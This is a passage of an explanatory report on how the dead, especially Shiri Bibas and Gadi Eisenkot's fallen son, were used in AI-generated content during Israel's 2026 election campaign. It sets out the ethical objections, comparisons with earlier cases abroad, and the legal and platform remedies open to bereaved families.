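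How the principle applies to the election content depends on what the content was. Content that described or depicted her death would plainly fall under the 2025 requests, which Pugach addressed to the general public as well as to officials. An AI-generated scene of her captivity would raise much the same problem, even if every detail were invented, because it would show viewers specifics that the family had asked others to leave out. An ordinary portrait beside a party slogan would break no request that the family is known to have made, although using it without asking would go against Bibas Levy's call for coordination. An invented quotation or endorsement would raise a new issue, since the 2025 statements do not address words falsely attributed to Shiri.

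The age of the requests also limits what they show about the family's wishes in October 2026. The family made them in the days around a funeral, while the forensic work was unfinished and officials kept asking for material. Twenty months later, the relatives might have minded less about details that were already widely known, or more about Shiri Bibas's appearance in an election they had not chosen to enter. The lack of a complaint that October does not show that they consented, and a politician who condemned the content in their name would be speaking for the family, which Bibas Levy had objected to outsiders doing.

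## How does this compare with other political uses of the dead?

The closest parallel in the same campaign is a Likud video from July 2026, in which many Israelis thought they recognised Gadi Eisenkot's dead son, Gal. Gal, a reservist in an army commando unit, died in a tunnel explosion in Gaza in December 2023. Netanyahu was among the thousands at his funeral.

### The video of Eisenkot

Netanyahu and Likud published the AI-generated video on the night of Monday 20 July. In it, Eisenkot runs with open arms towards a young man whose shirt bears a slogan about Israeli unity, then swerves at the last moment and hugs Mansour Abbas, the leader of the Arab party Ra'am. The video does not identify the young man, but Fox (2026) reported the next day, in *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son*, that many social-media users had immediately thought of Gal.

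Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose relatives Hamas had held. Einav Zangauker, whose son Matan spent 738 days in captivity, wrote that she had at first imagined Gal running to his father for a hug that "would have warmed the heart". Gil Dickmann, whose cousin Carmel Gat was murdered in a Gaza tunnel, replied to Netanyahu with a photograph of her and the hostages who died beside her. Limor Livnat, a former Likud minister, contrasted Eisenkot's loss with Netanyahu's son, who "spends his time in Miami". Eisenkot later told Channel 13 that the video left him with "deep contempt for Netanyahu and his entourage", according to The Straits Times.

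i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad* reports that Netanyahu's team denied any connection with Gal. The Jerusalem Post, which called the incident "cruel and reckless", reports a narrower denial, that the resemblance was not intentional. That does not rule out that the young man looked like Gal.

Likud then released a second version that replaced the young man with a woman. Netanyahu wrote alongside it that online extremists were spreading "false conspiracy theories" to hide the simple truth that Eisenkot could not form a government without the Arab parties and Yair Golan, who leads the left-wing Democrats. Yashar answered the political charge with a compilation of Likud politicians praising Abbas over the years. One of them, the minister Amichai Chikli, had been "very impressed" by Abbas's moderate line.

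The public evidence does not show whether anyone at Likud meant the figure to be Gal. The instructions and reference pictures that the makers gave the AI system would be much better evidence than viewers' impressions, since image generators often produce generic faces and people readily see a familiar one. The replacement doesn't show intent either, because a campaign might swap the figure to correct an accident or to retreat from a deliberate insult. But the makers should have foreseen the problem, because they showed a bereaved father running to embrace a man of about his dead son's age. The second version made the same political point without the younger man.

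Opponents can also use a candidate's dead child against her without a picture. Laly Derai, whose son died fighting in Gaza in 2024, stood for Amcha Israel, a new far-right party that wants to end exemptions from military service. She told the news agency AFP that a coordinated smear campaign had at times invoked her son's death and accused her of betraying his memory. Posters near her home in a West Bank settlement called on her to withdraw so as not to "put the country in danger". She also described phone calls at all hours, "disgusting comments on social media" and signs near the children's school buses. She said the campaign only strengthened her decision to enter politics.

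### How common AI content was

The most detailed count of AI content in the campaign began on 28 July, eight days after the video appeared. This is AI, a project led by Anat Ben-David of Israel's Open University, tracked the accounts of parties and politicians on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok. By mid-August those accounts had published 8,611 posts, of which 1,097, or 12.7 per cent, used AI, according to Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting*. Likud politicians published 773 of the AI posts, or 70 per cent, followed by the Democrats with 56 and Yashar with 38.

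Likud led partly because its primaries were approaching and many candidates were promoting themselves on small budgets. One of them, Ariel Kallner, published 179 of the items, more than three times as many as any rival party.

The share of posts with AI rose slowly after that. The Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il (2026) put it at 13.8 per cent on 19 August, or 1,507 of 10,928 posts. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* that by election day the researchers had analysed more than 50,000 posts and found AI in almost 15 per cent of them. Likud used AI in just under a third of its posts. Netanyahu's share had risen from 16 per cent in mid-August to more than a quarter.

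Ben-David's team counted anything with an AI component, so these figures cover more than deepfakes, although Kennedy uses that word for them. One of Netanyahu's items was a genuine interview with a man from Gaza, with threatening AI-made graphics added, and another was a picture marking the anniversary of a diplomatic agreement. The team looked first for a disclosure, a platform label or a watermark. If it found none, it ran detection software and had people review the results, so it may have missed some well-disguised material.

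The figures also don't measure how often dead people appeared in the campaign. The project followed only politicians and parties, so it would have missed anything from an anonymous channel or an unofficial supporters' page.

About half of respondents to an Israel Internet Association survey in August said they had seen AI used to attack or smear someone, according to Ynet's *One in four Israelis may use AI to decide vote in election*. Ifigenia Moutzi, a disinformation researcher, analysed election posts from the start of October for Kennedy and found that those made with AI drew nearly three times as many likes as others. This is compatible with Einhorn's finding that publishing more did not always bring a bigger response, because a few very popular posts can raise the average even when most attract little attention.

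Other countries had such campaigns before Israel did. *The apocalypse that wasn't* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) called the votes of 2024 "the first AI elections", and *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes the Fidesz party's heavy use of AI as a turning point in campaign strategy.

### Three earlier cases abroad

Politicians used the dead long before AI could imitate them. In 2018 Mollie Tibbetts, a 20-year-old student, disappeared while out running in Iowa. When police charged a farm worker from Mexico with her murder, President Donald Trump and other Republicans cited her death to argue for stricter immigration laws, less than three months before congressional elections. Her father, Rob Tibbetts, asked them in a newspaper column to stop. He accepted that the country should debate immigration, but he objected to politicians using his daughter to promote views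 she had considered racist.

Tibbetts's father objected to the political use of her death even though nobody had invented anything about it. His complaint resembles Ofri Bibas Levy's in 2025, but he also had evidence of what his daughter thought. The Bibas family's statements that year were about the family's own wishes, not Shiri's politics.

Joaquin Oliver's parents made the opposite choice. He was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 others at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. Before the 2020 presidential election, the first in which he would have been old enough to vote, Manuel and Patricia Oliver released a video in which an AI-generated Joaquin asks viewers to vote for politicians who will act on gun violence. In 2024 they had his voice recreated for a campaign that sent members of Congress messages in the voices of dead shooting victims. In his message, the synthetic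 voice says that his parents made it with AI.

The parents' consent didn't prevent criticism. In August 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of Joaquin on what would have been his 25th birthday. Many viewers found the interview distasteful, and some thought Acosta should have spoken to living survivors instead. The family had approved the recreation and nobody was hiding the use of AI, so these critics were objecting that an interview implies answers from a person, when only software was answering.

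In January 2024, weeks before Indonesia's general election, Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted a video in which an AI-generated Suharto urges people to vote for the party's candidates. Suharto, who died in 2008, governed Indonesia for about three decades, until 1998, with Golkar as his political machine. The video drew millions of views. Some Indonesians objected to the technique, and others to the flattering portrait of a man whose rule began amid mass killings.

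Golkar had a better claim to use Suharto's likeness than most parties would have to use a dead person's, because he had spent much of his life asking Indonesians to vote for it. But he could not have known its 2024 programme. He was also a head of state whose record was still a legitimate subject of political argument, so his case is a poor precedent for using the likeness of a private person such as Bibas.

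### The main arguments

Deception is the objection that most concerns voters. Likud's accounts posted a fabricated picture of two opposition leaders beside members of the Arab parties, and it reached WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes. In response, the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda* calls for a ban on using such material against political opponents. Sharon Haleva-Amir, a communications scholar at Reichman University, told Kennedy that people who cannot tell real from generated content end up believing nothing, so the damage can go beyond any one falsehood.

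But many AI posts deceive nobody. Kennedy describes one that shows Eisenkot carrying a baby with Abbas's face and another that shows him as a video-game criminal stealing right-wing votes. Few Indonesians can have thought Suharto was alive. A recreation of a dead person can still mislead viewers about what that person believed. Viewers could compare the artificial Suharto with decades of his real speeches, but they usually have no such record for a private person.

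Lack of consent is a harder objection to assess, because the dead cannot give or withdraw permission. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus would add that the dead cannot suffer, so nobody remains to be wronged. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued instead that some interests, such as the interest in a good reputation, outlive the person who had them, so others can harm someone after death. On his view, a false endorsement wrongs the dead person even if no relative ever sees it.

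In practice, relatives usually decide on the dead person's behalf. They knew the person and bear much of the burden, but they also have their own political views and may disagree with one another. The Olivers' approval is good evidence that the campaign respected the family, but weaker evidence of what Joaquin would have said at 25.

The third objection, harm to relatives, does not depend on deception, AI or intent. Nobody had to believe that the man in the Likud video was really Gal Eisenkot for it to hurt his father. If Likud's denial is true, the resemblance was not deliberate cruelty, but an accidental resemblance may upset a bereaved parent just as much.

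The freedom to argue about a public tragedy weighs against all this. Voters could hardly discuss the government's responsibility for 7 October without mentioning the people who died. If relatives could veto every reference that hurt them, they could also block accurate criticism of the government or the army. A veto would be hard to apply even with good will, because thousands of Israelis lost someone in the attack or the wars that followed, and they did not all support the same party. Dickmann's photograph of his cousin was political too, and a rule against using pictures of dead hostages in election arguments would have stopped him as well as Likud.

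Satire deserves some of the same protection. The Forward's *Netanyahu deploys AI videos as political weapon* describes earlier clips that mocked opposition leaders as puppets of Arab politicians. Those clips may be unfair or racist, but the politicians they targeted were alive and could reply. That is a reason to give satirists more latitude with them than with Shiri Bibas, a private citizen who is dead.

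### How the objections apply to three kinds of post

The form of the Bibas item is unconfirmed. It could be a real photograph with a slogan, an altered photograph or invented speech, for example, and the strength of each objection depends heavily on its form.

The deception argument is weakest when a party uses a real photograph with a slogan. A genuine picture of Bibas above the words "Never again" would contain nothing false, whichever party posted it. The slogan could still mislead viewers if it implied that she or her family backed a party, or if it put the picture in a false context.

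The other two objections still apply. Her relatives had not released her pictures for a party's use, and seeing her face in an advertisement might distress them. But the free-speech defence is strongest here, because the picture is genuine and the attack was a fair subject for an election. On balance, such a post could be tasteless but legitimate. A considerate campaign would ask the family first and, if they refused, make the argument without her picture.

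The arguments about an altered photograph depend largely on the alteration. Cropping a picture or tinting it orange doesn't change its factual content, so roughly the same arguments apply as for the original. Putting a party's ballot slip in Bibas's hand, or adding a politician to the scene of her abduction, would make the picture show something that never happened. Viewers who recognised the famous original might then trust the false part because the rest was familiar.

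Labels only partly solve this problem. As Calcalist points out, a notice that a picture contains AI does not tell viewers which part is artificial. The Central Elections Committee also told Kennedy that fakes can leave a lasting impression even when labeled.

A significant alteration also weakens the free-speech defence. Someone who wants to remind voters of the abduction can use the genuine footage, so a ban on faking a detail would restrict them little. Obvious caricature does not deceive, since nobody takes it for a record of events, but it may hurt relatives most if it depicts a murdered mother.

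All three objections are strongest against a fabricated voice or quotation that asks people to vote a certain way. Viewers could mistake the words for a real recording or message from before Bibas's death. She could not disown them, and her relatives would hear a political opinion in something like her voice.

A clear disclosure would remove most of the deception, as it did in Joaquin Oliver's message to Congress, and the family's agreement would answer much of the objection about consent. Without that agreement, even a disclosed imitation would use Bibas's authority to support a view she may never have held. Inventing words for the dead can be acceptable in plays and novels, which audiences usually understand as fiction and which are often about public figures who died long ago. Those justifications don't apply to an election post about a woman who died three years earlier.

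People can also appeal to the dead without impersonating them. When Livnat attacked the July video, she wrote that Arthur Finkelstein, an American strategist who had worked for Netanyahu and died in 2017, "would never have approved a video like this". She was guessing at his opinion in her own name, so readers could judge the claim as hers. A campaigner who believed that Shiri Bibas would have supported a party could say so in the same way. Bibas's relatives might find this presumptuous, but nobody would mistake it for her own words.

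## What rules applied, and who could have had the content removed?

There is no known complaint, petition or police report about the Shiri Bibas content, and no known removal. Kahan mentions none of these. Anyone who wanted the content taken down on election day could have gone to the Central Elections Committee, a court, the platform or the police. Most of the rules they could have relied on protect rival parties, voters or living people, so their chances depended heavily on what the content was and who had posted it.

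### The election propaganda law

The Elections (Propaganda Methods) Law of 1959 limits how parties may campaign in Israel. Under section 17B, a petitioner can ask the chair of the Central Elections Committee for an injunction, such as an order that a party delete a post. Noam Sohlberg, the chair in 2026 and deputy president of the Supreme Court, decided these petitions alone. Under the committee's 2015 rules of procedure, the chairs of regional election committees can also hear some petitions.

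Sohlberg relied on section 13 to act against faked pictures of politicians. The section bans propaganda for one party "in a form or manner that constitutes an unfair interference" with another party's propaganda, as translated in *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law* by the law firm S. Horowitz. The Knesset's 1969 amendment, *חוק הבחירות (דרכי תעמולה) (תיקון מס' 3)*, makes the ban apply all year, not only during a campaign.

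Section 2A1, which the Knesset added in a 2022 election act, bans anonymous election notices. According to an Israel Democracy Institute opinion on a bill in June 2026, the ban binds candidates, groups linked to a parliamentary party, groups active in the election and anyone acting for them. It also covers election content that somebody paid to publish, but not an unpaid post by a private person who hides their name.

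Petitioners don't have to be politicians. In early 2026 a lawyer, Shahar Ben Meir, petitioned in his own name against videos of Ben-Gvir on a police boat and touring a prison. A relative of Shiri Bibas could probably have petitioned too, but would have had to show that the post broke the propaganda law. Distress to the family would not have been enough under section 13.

### The labelling rules

On 26 July 2026 the committee published rules on labelling AI content, under a new section of the law, 2A2. Israel National News reported that the committee had initiated the legislation. According to Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*, a campaign had to include a notice, which could be either a sentence stating that all or part of the content was digitally created or materially altered, or one of two standard symbols. The notice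 had to be prominent, in a contrasting colour and in the same language as the content.

On a picture, the notice had to be at least 5 per cent of the picture's height or 10 points, whichever was greater. A video had to show the notice throughout, and an audio clip had to include it at the beginning and the end, read at about the same speed and volume as the rest.

The rules required disclosure but did not ban AI. The Israel Democracy Institute had supported the disclosure duty because it did not restrict the political message, but warned that the bill's wording was too broad and vague to enforce. Anyone who followed the rules was presumed to have met the duty to disclose, but still had to meet all other legal requirements, including those on accuracy.

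A realistic generated scene of Bibas's captivity would have needed an AI label, as would a photograph edited to put a ballot slip in her hand, but a genuine photograph of her beside a slogan would not. A party that added the correct label would have met this requirement even if her family objected to the picture.

It is less clear whether the duty reached private citizens. The presumption covers any "person" who attaches a notice, but The Jerusalem Post described the rules as aimed at Israeli parties. The newspaper also doubted that the rules would stop anonymous networks or foreign governments.

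### What the chair ordered removed

Sohlberg's ruling on Likud's picture of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid with members of the Arab parties predates the labelling rules. Bennett petitioned against the picture and suspected it was made with AI, but offered no proof. According to S. Horowitz, Sohlberg found that the picture breached section 13 regardless of how Likud had made it, partly because it looked authentic. He held that political free speech did not include a "freedom to fabricate reality", and ordered Likud to remove the picture from everywhere it had posted it.

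Sohlberg refused to make Likud publish a correction. Bennett had waited a week to petition, and Sohlberg thought a correction might revive the story and spread the propaganda again. Relatives of a dead person could have the same problem, since a public apology would show the person's face to people who had missed the post, or at least tell them about it.

Eisenkot's party and a civic group, Voters in Israel, petitioned over a video from the Religious Zionist Party, which Smotrich leads. In the AI-generated part, Eisenkot shakes hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, and then Mansour Abbas joins them. Ettinger reports that Sohlberg ruled for the petitioners on 26 July because the scene never happened, looked real and suggested a political tie between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas that did not exist.

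Sohlberg found the party's caption about AI beside the video insufficient because of its wording and because Facebook users would not always notice it. He ordered the party and Smotrich to delete the video from all platforms they controlled. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Election Misinformation Dispute in Israel*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, also records a petition by Eisenkot's party but does not give its date, so it is unclear how long Sohlberg took to rule.

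The order had little lasting effect. According to Walla's *לאחר פסיקת סולברג* (2026) ("After Sohlberg's ruling"), the Religious Zionist Party took the video down and immediately reposted it with a label stating that AI had generated the images. The label made it easier for voters to tell that the handshake was invented, but it would do little for a family that objected to the picture itself.

Eisenkot also lost a case, over a video he had posted on 10 July. It shows him walking past AI-generated soldiers who fight in what appears to be a Lebanese village, salute at a ceremony and knock on a door, apparently to tell a family of a death. Likud petitioned on 21 July under section 2A, which bans the use of public assets in propaganda. Eisenkot's lawyers argued that AI images were equally available to every party, so he had gained no unfair access to public assets.

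Sohlberg rejected that argument in his decision of 6 August. He treated the army's uniform as an intangible public asset, and reasoned that a campaign uses it the same way whether it films actors in uniform or generates them. He ordered Eisenkot and his party to delete the video and pay Likud 5,000 shekels in costs. Ettinger and Azulay reported that Likud called the video a "cynical" use of soldiers.

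The decision came 16 days after the petition and 27 days after the post. Likud had asked for a temporary order, but Sohlberg refused to issue one, partly because the party had waited 11 days to petition and partly because the case raised various questions.

In both this ruling and the one on Bennett's petition, Sohlberg looked at what the picture showed rather than how it was made. A party therefore could not have defended a doctored picture of Bibas by proving it had used ordinary editing software. Under the Eisenkot ruling, a post that surrounded her with uniformed soldiers might have been unlawful because of the uniforms, even if her appearance in it broke no rule.

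Einhorn reported on 31 August that two videos suspected of using AI had reached the committee and that their publishers had removed them. A week later he reported that Sohlberg had set a limit for Benny Gantz, a former defence minister, in a dispute over AI-generated children in propaganda. That dispute would be relevant if the Bibas content also showed her sons. By 28 September Lapid and Golan had also been forced to take down posts, so removals affected prominent opposition politicians as well as the right.

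### Too slow, or too concerned with trivia?

The Jerusalem Post called for tougher enforcement in an editorial prompted by the Likud video of Eisenkot. It called for a fast and transparent process for complaints about synthetic media, arguing that a ruling is worthless if it arrives weeks after a fake has reached hundreds of thousands of voters. It also called for meaningful penalties, since a campaign that risks only the late removal of its content may decide that breaking the rules is worthwhile. It opposed any ban on satire and said the law should target deception.

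Sohlberg's record supports much of this. Eisenkot's video was online for almost four weeks. The 5,000 shekels was an award of legal costs rather than a fine, and it is a trivial sum for a national campaign.

A column in Walla, *המסר מותר, הפיקסל אסור* (2026) ("The message is allowed, the pixel is forbidden"), argued that a committee facing bots, deepfakes and influence campaigns was spending precious hours on whether a cannon visible for a few seconds in the background was a forbidden use of army property. Likud had also petitioned over army footage in a 23-second video by Bennett.

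The two criticisms can both be true, since ruling on cannons takes time that could be spent on deepfakes. But the chair does not choose his cases. Parties file them, often to embarrass a rival, and the Knesset wrote the ban on using public assets. In the Eisenkot ruling, Sohlberg worried that propaganda law might restrict the content of political debate too much. He also left open whether a brief or marginal use of a public asset breaks the law. If he had ruled early on that fleeting background details were exempt, parties would have had less reason to file such petitions.

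Faster rulings also risk mistakes, because a judge who must decide within an hour has little time to hear the other side or check whether a picture is fake. Removing genuine criticism of the government on election day would also harm voters, and nobody could fully repair that harm after the polls closed.

### Privacy and defamation after death

Israeli law gives relatives few ways to sue over the use of a dead person's likeness. The Defamation Law of 1965 treats a defamatory statement about a dead person much like one about a living person, except that no one can bring a civil claim over it. The state can prosecute, but only if the dead person's spouse, child, grandchild, parent, brother or sister asks it to. Yarden Bibas or Dana Silberman-Sitton could therefore have made the request, but Ofri Bibas Levy, a sister-in-law, could not.

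Such a prosecution would also require a defamatory statement and proof that the publisher intended to cause harm. An invented quotation of Bibas endorsing a party is false, but it may not degrade her in the eyes of others. Many Israelis vote for each of the large parties, and a court would hesitate to call support for one of them shameful.

Under the Protection of Privacy Law of 1981, Bibas's relatives could not have sued over the October 2026 content as a violation of her privacy. The law lets close relatives sue over a violation of a dead person's privacy only if it happened in the last six months of the person's life and the person had not sued over it. Bibas had died almost three years before the content was posted. Yarden could have sued in his own right if the content also showed him or revealed something private about him.

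Copyright might have been more useful. The person who takes a family photograph usually owns the copyright in it, and large platforms routinely act on copyright notices because they risk liability if they ignore them. The family could have relied on copyright only for a picture that one of them took, not for the footage that Shiri Bibas's abductors and others filmed on 7 October.

### Platforms and image generators

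Platform rules for the election mostly protected politicians and institutions. The Jerusalem Post describes one company's ban on using AI to impersonate candidates, parties, the Central Elections Committee or media organisations. A fake message from Shiri Bibas would not obviously break this ban, since she was never a candidate. The company can sometimes label AI content from other services automatically by reading data in the file about its origin, and it puts invisible watermarks in content made with its own tools, but it cannot detect all fabricated content.

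Some platforms have procedures for bereaved relatives, but these mainly cover images of death. X, for example, has allowed immediate family to ask it to remove pictures or videos of a person's death or the moments around it, while reserving the right to keep newsworthy material. A portrait of Bibas in an election post would not qualify, and X could keep the abduction footage on the grounds that it is newsworthy.

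Makers of image generators can refuse to depict someone in the first place. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful clips, and it let representatives of other dead public figures ask for the same. But relatives have to know about the risk and ask in advance, and one company's block does not affect other companies' tools or models that people run on their own computers.

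### The police effort before the vote

The Shin Bet handled foreign operations, while the police dealt with people inside Israel. Turgeman (2026), in *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears*, reports that a police intelligence unit called Matzpen had monitored the internet for six months. On Sunday 25 October, two days before the vote, the police announced that the unit had secured the removal of two networks from X and Facebook.

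The police acknowledged that they could identify and disrupt only a small proportion of those responsible. Impersonation and fake accounts can amount to criminal impersonation or forgery, but the unit put stopping harmful activity ahead of finding and prosecuting everyone behind it. Police officials expected the practice to continue until those involved believed they could face heavy fines or prison.

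That order of priorities makes sense in the last days of a campaign, when a prosecution would come too late to help voters. It also means that the police can remove an account without ever finding out who ran it, in which case a family wouldn't find out either.

### A relative's options at noon on election day

Suppose that at noon on 27 October, ten hours before the polls close, a relative of Shiri Bibas finds a post on X that uses Shiri's face to urge people to vote for a party.

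Reporting the post to X is the quickest step. Any user can do it in minutes, without hiring a lawyer or knowing who posted it. A relative should first save the link, a screenshot and the time, since a deleted post is hard to investigate. X might act within hours or not at all. The relative's report would be strongest if it could point to a fake account, a family photograph whose copyright they hold, or images of Bibas's death.

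A petition to the committee takes more work. The relative would first have to contact whoever posted the content, because Sohlberg had dismissed an earlier petition whose filer gave the other side no notice. A lawyer could demand removal at noon with a deadline of an hour or two, then petition the committee for removal and ask for a temporary order. Acting the same day would avoid the delay that counted against Likud in the Eisenkot case. The committee quickly answered a rumour about spoiled ballot slips on election day, but hearing two sides and issuing an order is much harder.

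If the post was a realistic fake, a relative seeking its removal could argue that the party had failed to label it, or that a false endorsement misled voters and so interfered unfairly with other parties' campaigns. Neither argument would work if the photograph was genuine and the slogan honest.

A civil court would probably be slower. Election day is a public holiday, so the relative would need a duty judge, and Israeli courts are reluctant to block a publication before a full hearing. An urgent order would be even harder to get because there is no civil claim for defaming the dead. A lawyer's letter costs little and might achieve more, since a party might rather delete the post than argue with a bereaved family on election day. The family used such a letter in 2025.

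Anyone can also complain to the police, and Matzpen was working until the polls closed. Eisenkot's party had complained to the police when someone forged a public message in its name. A fake message attributed to Shiri Bibas would resemble that case, but a tasteless use of a real photograph would give the police no obvious crime to investigate.

The options also vary with the poster:

| Who posted it | Committee | Court | Police or Shin Bet |
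|---|---|---|---|
| A party or candidate | The best case: section 13, the ban on anonymous notices and the labelling rules all apply | A known defendant, but weak grounds | Little role unless there is forgery or impersonation |
| A private citizen | Weaker: an unpaid post escapes the ban on anonymous notices, and the labelling duty is uncertain | Possible if the name is real | Little role unless there is forgery or impersonation |
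| An anonymous channel | An order needs someone to carry it out, perhaps the platform | The relative must first find out whom to sue | Police may get a fake account removed without naming its owner |
| A foreign network | An order is hard to enforce abroad | Almost no practical use | The Shin Bet's responsibility, usually through the platform |

Petitioners have tried to get around anonymity before. In the 2021 campaign, Lapid's party named Facebook Israel in a petition over a deepfake of him. In the same campaign, the right-wing party Yamina petitioned against the advertising company Outbrain to learn who had paid for sponsored links on Haaretz's website. Outbrain might have been able to identify its paying customer, but a free Telegram channel may leave no payment record.

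The family would have the most difficulty getting content removed if a foreign network had posted it. The State Comptroller's July 2026 report on foreign influence online, which covered content removal and the regulation of social networks, found that as of March 2026 Israel had no comprehensive national policy on foreign influence campaigns and no designated authority to coordinate the response, according to The Jerusalem Post. A relative who suspected that Iran was behind a post would have had no single office to contact, and so would have had to report it to the platform and the police and hope that one of them passed it on.

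Even a successful complaint would usually remove only the copies that somebody had found. Other users could have saved the picture by the evening and sent it to private WhatsApp groups, where neither the family nor the committee could see it.
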